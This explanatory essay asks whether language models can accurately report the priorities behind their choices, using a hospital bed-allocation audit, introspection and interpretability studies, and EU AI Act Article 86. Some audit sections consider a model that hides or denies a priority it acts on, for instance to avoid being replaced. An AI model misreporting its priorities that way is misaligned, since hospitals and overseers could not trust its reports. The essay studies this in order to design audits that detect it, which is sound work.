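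When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method also gives the right answer, so checking the description against the result would not reveal that the model had used a different method. A model trained on thousands of explanations of how doctors allocate beds could likewise describe its own decisions as a doctor would, even if it made them differently.

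Internal evidence can also support what a model writes. When the same kind of model had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found activity representing the step it described, which was taking the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they sometimes found no sign of any calculation. Finding no sign of a step is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. It also took people hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, and a patient's record is much longer.

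*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) suggests how a model could use information without being able to report it. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding information that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the tool identifies an internal pattern that, on average across a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The J-space is the part of the model's activity built from a few of these patterns.

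In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-space part of a concept accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the concept's internal representation. When the researchers replaced this part with that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the representation instead did so in only 5%.

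Other experiments show that a model's report can fail to match its behaviour. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model needed the same information for writing and for reporting, but that information reached the output by different routes.

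In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke the lines at about the right point, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

A choice between patients could work like either task. If waiting time influences the choice the way line length influences a line break, the model's report might omit it even though it affects every decision. If the choice also depends on the J-space, the report is more likely to be grounded. One experiment points to the second possibility. The model learned that its last choice between A and B had made it happy or sad, then had to repeat the choice or switch. Swapping the patterns for repeating and switching reversed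 its decision in both cases. But the prompt named both strategies and told the model to consider them, which encourages deliberate reasoning. A quick choice with several competing attributes may not work the same way.

Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own models, but Anthropic also invited comments from several outside experts, which were published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for mental processes they can't observe. They think the J-space has a similar limit, and cite the addition example, but say that researchers have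 not yet documented this limit well enough.

### Detecting an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested whether Claude models could detect a passing thought planted in them, rather than a lasting priority. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, he added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity, and in others he added nothing. The visible text was the same either way, so the model could not use it to tell whether an injection had occurred. Some of the models detected a modest but clearly nonzero share of the injections, and they rarely reported one that had not happened.

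In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this design requires privileged access, but argue that a model could pass by noticing that something was unusual. They repeated the experiment on open models, because outsiders can't inject patterns into the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also added a third type of trial that changed only the text, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, but they often labelled the text-only trials as injections too.

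When the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they had no right answer for a manipulated text, so those mistakes are weak evidence. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models could have succeeded in the original task just by being sensitive to irregularities in general. The researchers don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach them to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

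For reports of priorities, identifying the concept matters more than detecting the injection. A model that detects only that something is odd can't report whether it is favouring urgency or waiting time. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. Gurnee and colleagues got a more favourable result with Claude. When they injected a concept's J-space pattern, such as the one for lightning, while the model read the question, it later named the concept in most trials.

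The two findings may not conflict. Gurnee and colleagues injected patterns that they had selected because they make the model produce particular words, which makes those patterns easier for the model to name. The model produced "lightning" only where the question called for it, not earlier in its answer, so the pattern did more than trigger the word automatically. But a priority that affects choices through some other pattern might be much harder for the model to name. When the researchers injected only the part of a concept outside the J-space, the model rarely reported it, even at several times the strength.

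### Reports that another observer could have made

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case where a language model only appears to have privileged access. Models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. Song and colleagues found that these reports followed the style of the text the model had just written. A model that had written a factual sentence generally reported a low temperature, regardless of the actual setting.

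*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models in Song and colleagues' work predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models', so anyone reading the same text could have made the same guess. In an earlier study, Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

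Singh and colleagues found the same problem in experiments that asked models to predict labels based on their own internal activity. In one, the label described whether a model relied more on what it had learned or on a false statement in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted the first of two such labels correctly 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the most common answer.

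Some of the evidence is positive. In Binder and colleagues' study, models predicted their own responses better than outside observers did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that a system for interpreting a model's internal activity usually works better when it is built from that model rather than another. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, so a model's success on one task, such as predicting its response, is not a reason to trust its report about something else, such as the weight it gives to a patient's age.

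Singh and colleagues call a report introspective in the strong sense only if the model has privileged access to its own state and also represents that state as a state, which they call second-order computation. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, and the alteration would cause them, but the system would not be monitoring itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows Lindsey in setting a similar condition, and also requires reports to be accurate and to depend causally on the state they describe.

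This condition matters for claims about self-awareness, but less for an audit. A thermometer doesn't represent its own state in this sense, but a nurse can rely on it because temperature causes the reading. A report of attribute weights would be equally useful if the weights reliably caused it. The planted-priority experiments meet this weaker standard better than most. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments have strong controls against guessing from the input, but still doubt whether the models' reports depend on their current state or on knowledge stored during training. An auditor should share that doubt, because later training could change a model's choices without updating the stored knowledge it uses to describe them.

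### What probes and interventions can establish about a priority

To test whether a model considers waiting time when it allocates a bed, researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect whether a patient has waited a long time. If the probe works, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it to choose. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, but replacing it affected only the reports and the questions that required further inference.

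Researchers can test whether waiting time affects a model's choice between patients by weakening the model's representation of it. If the model stops favouring the patient who has waited longer, that representation contributed to the decision. If nothing changes, waiting time may still matter through a route the intervention missed. Neither result shows whether the model can report its priority. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier work, in which researchers changed an internal representation, saw the model's answers change, and took this as evidence of self-monitoring.

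Researchers testing whether a report is grounded have to change the priority inside the model and see whether its choices and its report change together. Lindsey describes an experiment of roughly this kind. Atticus Wang and colleagues forced a model to learn risky behaviour through a single pattern added to its internal activity. The model still described itself as risk-seeking, so one internal change was enough to produce both the behaviour and the description. For attribute weights, the closest equivalent is Atkinson and colleagues' test of whether the parts of an adapter that matter for choices also produce the report.

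An attribute weight is also a quantity, and current tools are much better at finding concepts than quantities. The Jacobian lens looks for patterns tied to single words, so it might show that a model is considering urgency but not whether urgency's weight is 0.5 or 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another in 192 trials and got the expected answer in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the replacement raised that to 101. Replacements worked best for countries and poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the tool finds the wrong patterns for them.

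*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closer to reading a quantity from inside a model. It had models choose between investment portfolios and assumed a formula in which a single number, the model's aversion to risk, determines how much each portfolio is worth to it. In open models, the researchers could read a signal of that worth from internal activity. They also trained one open model to have preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched them closely. But the signal measures aversion to risk only if the formula is right. A model that refuses any patient below some level of urgency, or counts dependents only when they are young, has no single weight for urgency or dependents that a probe could find.

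## What a mismatch can mean, and how to use self-reports in an audit

Few hospitals can inspect a model's internal activity, so an auditor usually has only the model's stated priorities and its choices. When the two disagree, the auditor has to reword the questions and change the cases to find out why.

Suppose that, according to its self-report, a hospital's model ignores age when it assigns beds. The auditor shows it 100 pairs of patients who differ only in age, and it picks the younger patient 70 times. At least eight explanations could fit this result. The self-report would be roughly true under some of them and a lie under only one, and they call for different remedies.

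### Eight explanations for one mismatch

The simplest explanations for a mismatch are chance and a slight preference that decides between nearly equal options. A model that ignored age would pick the younger patient about 50 times, give or take five, so 70 is too many to be chance. But the patients differ only in age, so even a slight preference for younger patients would settle the choice. The auditor can test this by making the older patient slightly more urgent and asking again. If the model now picks the older patient nearly every time, age is only a tiebreaker, and "no part" was a small exaggeration.

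The question format may also have exaggerated the preference, as forced choices did in some of the experiments on general values. The auditor can add a coin toss as a third answer. If the model chooses the coin toss in most of the 100 pairs, its statement about age was closer to the truth than the forced choices suggested.

The model may also have taken "Does age play a part?" to mean "Should age play a part?" The auditor can ask whether age should count and, in a separate conversation, how often the model would pick the younger of two otherwise identical patients. If the model answers "no" to the first question and "about 70% of the time" to the second, then it can describe its choices correctly, and its original statement was about ethics.

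A model might favor younger patients only because it believes they are more likely to survive treatment. To test this, the auditor can add the same survival estimate to both patients' records. If the preference disappears, the model needs better medical information, and the hospital has learned little about how the model values age. If the preference remains, the auditor should ask the model for each patient's chance of survival in a separate conversation, in case it didn't believe the estimate in the records. Similarly, ChatGPT Health could have missed emergencies because of its beliefs about the patients or because of how it weighed missed emergencies against false alarms.

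A mismatch may also mean that the model has no stable priority about age. It might favour the young when the prompt says "patients" and the old when it says "people". Repeating one prompt would not reveal this, because the answers to that prompt might be consistent. The auditor has to fit the weights on one wording and test whether they predict choices on another. If the predictions fail, the model has no general priority about age that a self-report could describe.

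Training may have changed what the model says without changing what it chooses. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, and most people would approve of "age plays no part". If this is the explanation, the model should play down attributes that sound discriminatory but describe neutral ones, such as waiting time, fairly accurately. A better test is to compare the model with an earlier version, which requires the developer's help. If the earlier version made the same choices but admitted the preference, then later training taught the model to deny it.

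Lack of access can be hard to tell apart from this. A model with no information about why it chose might describe a fair hospital policy, and that answer would also leave out age. Planted priorities can help separate the two explanations. The auditor could train one copy of the model to favour younger patients and another to favour patients with even record numbers, a priority nobody has any reason to hide. If neither copy can report what it learned, lack of access is the likely reason. If only the second copy can, something specific to the sensitive subject is suppressing the report.

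To misreport a priority deliberately, a model must have the correct answer available and give a different one because of the consequences it expects. To test for this, the auditor can tell the model in some conversations that the hospital will replace any model that uses age, and in others that its answer will have no effect. If the model makes the same choices in both conditions but admits to using age only when its answer has no effect, a lack of access to its own priorities can't easily explain the denials. The auditor should also ask about priorities the model doesn't have, such as a preference for patients with short surnames, because a model that admits to every priority when the stakes are low hasn't shown that it knows which ones it has.

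A mismatch alone doesn't show deception, because seven other explanations could also account for it. More than one can apply at once. For example, a model with a slight preference for youth, little introspective access to that preference and a habit of giving respectable answers would make the same 70 choices and give the same denial.

Agreement is just as easy to misread. If the model had picked the younger patient 50 times, its statement about age would have been correct, but a model that denies using any sensitive attribute will be right about some of them. The model may also choose in line with what it has just said if the auditor asks about age and then presents the patients in the same conversation. That would show that it can follow its own statement, but not that it knew how it would otherwise have chosen.

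### What people know about their own choices

Psychologists have long argued about the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes didn't notice something that had strongly influenced their response, or noticed it but didn't realize it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly have caused them. If so, an onlooker could often give the same explanation.

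In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) quotes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that the evidence was consistent with "the most pessimistic view" of people's ability to report accurately on their thinking. He treats their dispute with Ericsson and Simon over verbal reports as typical of how polarised the subject had become.

Recent evidence on choices like those in the model experiments is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices.

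The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

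Part of the improvement on older research may come from better modelling. Morris and colleagues point out that studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In their own data, only 40% of participants did this. The others used shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which each option was better. The older studies could therefore have treated accurate descriptions of these shortcuts as mistakes.

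To test whether people had privileged access to their own weights, the researchers showed other participants all the choices one person had made and paid them to work out that person's weights. These observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers knew something the observers didn't, which may have come from introspection or from prior self-knowledge, such as knowing they disliked small homes. People who were familiar with choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, which is some evidence against prior self-knowledge as the explanation, but Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled it out.

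People's self-reports are also less accurate in some settings. In one study of school choice in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents' ratings of each attribute's importance had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the weights fitted to their choices. Yet using the parents' stated weights instead of the fitted ones would have changed only 17.6% of the 2,996 choices. Stated weights can be rather inaccurate and still predict most choices, because many choices would be the same under a wide range of weights.

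The comparison with language models fails in several ways. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked for the weights right after the choices. A model asked for its weights in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier choices. If it is asked in the same conversation, it can read the choices and infer the weights from them, as the human observers did.

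Independent observers are also harder to find for models than for people. People can have quite different tastes in homes, but language models have often learned from much the same text and may have similar priorities. If another model guesses how much weight a model gives each consideration as accurately as the model reports it, this may be because both would make the same choices. The guess shows that the report can be explained without privileged access, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such access.

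One limitation probably applies to models too. Morris and colleagues presented the attributes in a table, and they suspect that people are less aware of influences that nobody has listed. Many of the model experiments also named the attributes in advance. A patient's notes may contain hundreds of details, and a model that can say which of four listed attributes mattered most may be unable to identify the sentence in the notes that changed its decision.

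### Carrying out the audit

An auditor should first collect the model's self-reports in new conversations that contain no choices. The questions should specify a scale, for instance by asking how much extra waiting time would outweigh one step of urgency. The auditor should word each question in several ways and ask the model separately what ought to count.

Repeating the questions makes the average more precise but not necessarily more accurate. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the attribute scores that models gave also implied a choice. These implied choices were more consistent than the models' actual choices but described them imperfectly. Across reordered and repeated versions of a problem, two implied choices agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for two actual choices. But the most common implied choice matched the regression's prediction in only 73.8% of problems, compared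 with 87.0% for the most common actual choice.

The auditor then uses the stated weights, without further fitting, to predict choices the model hasn't yet made. The auditor should fit the regression weights on a separate set of choices, so that both sets of weights can be tested on the same new cases.

Several comparisons show how much the stated weights add. Equal weights show how well someone could predict the choices knowing only which attributes are relevant. Another model's guess, made from the task description alone, shows how well general knowledge predicts them. A second guess, from a model that has also seen a sample of the choices, serves the same purpose as the observers in Morris and colleagues' study. The regression shows how predictable the choices are from the listed attributes.

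To test individual explanations, the auditor occludes the attribute the model named. The auditor also needs to run two controls on the same cases, one equalising another attribute and one repeating the original prompt unchanged.

Finally, the auditor breaks the results down by margin and by patient group. Mismatches at narrow margins may be near-ties, so the auditor investigates wide-margin mismatches first. In Freedman and Toni's data, the highest-scoring attribute differed from the driver in 55.3% of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins and 18.8% in the quarter with the largest. The breakdown by patient group can show whether a report that is accurate for most patients is badly wrong for a few.

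### A report that adds one point

Suppose an auditor tests a bed-allocation model on 1,000 held-out choices. The model's stated weights correctly predict 70% of them. Equal weights, which the auditor could use without asking the model anything, predict 69%, and a fitted regression predicts 80%. The self-report therefore improves on equal weights by one percentage point, and the regression improves on them by eleven.

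Even that one-point advantage may be due to chance. The stated weights and equal weights make the same prediction in most cases, so only the cases where they differ can show which is better. Suppose they differ in 150 cases, and the stated weights are right in 80 and equal weights in 70. If the two were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 12, the square root of 150, so a gap of 10 is little evidence that the stated weights are better. At the same rate of disagreement, the auditor would need about 6,000 choices for a one-point advantage to be twice the gap that chance would typically produce.

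The picture changes when the auditor separates the pairs that include a patient over 75.

| Pairs | Number | Stated weights | Another model's guess | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 69% | 80% |
| No patient over 75 | 800 | 74% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| At least one patient over 75 | 200 | 54% | 58% | 65% | 80% |

For most pairs, the stated weights are four points better than equal weights. For pairs with a patient over 75, they are 11 points worse and not much better than tossing a coin. If 60 of the 150 disagreements are in this group, the stated weights are right in 19 of them and equal weights are right in 41. That gap of 22 is nearly three times what chance would typically produce. The problem didn't show in the average because the gain on most pairs almost cancelled out the loss on pairs with a patient over 75.

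Overall, the other model's guess predicts the choices about as well as the self-report does, so the audit has found no sign of privileged access. The guess is also poor for the oldest patients. Perhaps the audited model's choices depend on age, and neither the self-report nor the guess accounts for that. The auditor can test this with matched pairs and the other checks described earlier.

Real self-reports may add as little as this invented one. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the summed scores predicted the same option as the regression in 76.7% of cases, and the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. If the scores' disagreements with the regression are unrelated to the regression's errors, the scores would correctly predict about 66% of choices (0.767 × 0.804 + 0.233 × 0.196), slightly below the 69.2% for equal weights. The true figure could be higher, since the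 scores may reflect something that the regression misses.

Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the model and the task. The scores agreed with the regression's predictions in 87.6% of drug cases for GPT-5-mini with thinking, but in only 52.2% of software cases for GPT-5-nano without it. Switching thinking on lowered GPT-5-mini's figure for software from 85.3% to 62.6%. A hospital that changes its model, its settings or the kind of decision would have to run the audit again.

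### What each use of a self-report requires

Self-reports are most useful as hypotheses, which an auditor can test without first knowing whether they are true. If a model says it took into account that a patient lives alone, the auditor can vary that detail and see whether the choices change. A regression can't reveal the effect of a detail that nobody thought to include. But an attribute the model doesn't mention may still affect its choices, so the auditor can't drop it from the list of things to test on that basis.

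An explanation to a patient has to be true of that patient's case, and a model that is right about 90% of patients may be wrong about this one. Before telling a patient that someone else got the bed because that person's case was more urgent, the hospital should check that the recommendation changes when both cases are equally urgent, and repeat the test enough times to rule out chance. If the recommendation doesn't change, urgency may still have been one of several sufficient reasons, and the hospital would have to look for the others. The explanation should also include what the staff did with the recommendation.

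A claim of compliance needs the strongest evidence, because it usually covers every patient and often asserts that something has no effect. A model's statement that it ignores race is almost no evidence, since a model that used race might say the same. The hospital needs matched cases in which only the patient's race differs, and enough of them to limit how large an undetected effect could be. If changing race alters none of 300 decisions, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would be 100 decisions a year in a hospital that makes 10,000. If the model's answers vary between runs, the hospital also has to check whether changing race alters decisions more than repeating the same case does.

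Developers face the same problem if they use a model's description of its own values as evidence that training worked, because training that changed only the description would produce the same evidence. A developer can at least compare the model before and after training, which a hospital usually can't do.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve AI. The current wording is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those in point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

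Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. AI built into medical devices comes under Annex I, as the law firm COBALT notes. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

Article 86 requires the organisation using the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It doesn't mention attribute weights or require the model's own account of its reasons. A hospital might explain that software gave the patient a low urgency score, mainly because the patient's oxygen level was normal, and that a nurse reviewed the score. If the hospital took the reason for the score from the model's explanation without testing it, the hospital's explanation might be clear but wrong about a main element of the decision.

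The date when the right takes effect is less clear. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't named in that postponement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

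The right seems to apply already on paper, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. On a more cautious reading, patients can't count on the right before December 2027. Even then, the amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

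The right may also have little practical effect. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A legal opinion published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it remains secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Better self-reports or more behavioural tests

The best argument for improving self-reports is that behavioural tests cover only the factors someone thought to vary. A regression on urgency, benefit and waiting time can't detect that a model favours patients whose notes are well written. Tests also need many similar decisions, while a hospital may see a particular combination of conditions only once a year. A reliable self-report could explain the decision in that one case, and it could describe a rule that a weighted sum can't represent.

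Training can also make reports more accurate, as the planted-priority experiments showed, so models that reported poorly in other studies might improve with training.

The first argument for relying on behaviour is that the model's decisions, not its descriptions of them, determine which patients get beds. An auditor has to test a report against choices before trusting it, and by then has most of the data needed for a regression, which usually predicts the choices better than the report does. Training models to give better reports could also make audits harder. If a developer trains a model until its stated weights match the regression on a standard set of cases, agreement on that set no longer shows whether the model can describe its other decisions.

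Behavioural tests should come first wherever a hospital can collect enough comparable decisions, especially for claims about discrimination. Spending on better self-reports is easiest to justify for rare cases and for influences that nobody has listed. Developers would need to leave some planted priorities out of the self-report training and test the reports on those. They would also need to show that the trained reports predict unplanted choices better than another model's guess does, including for the patient groups where that guess is least accurate.
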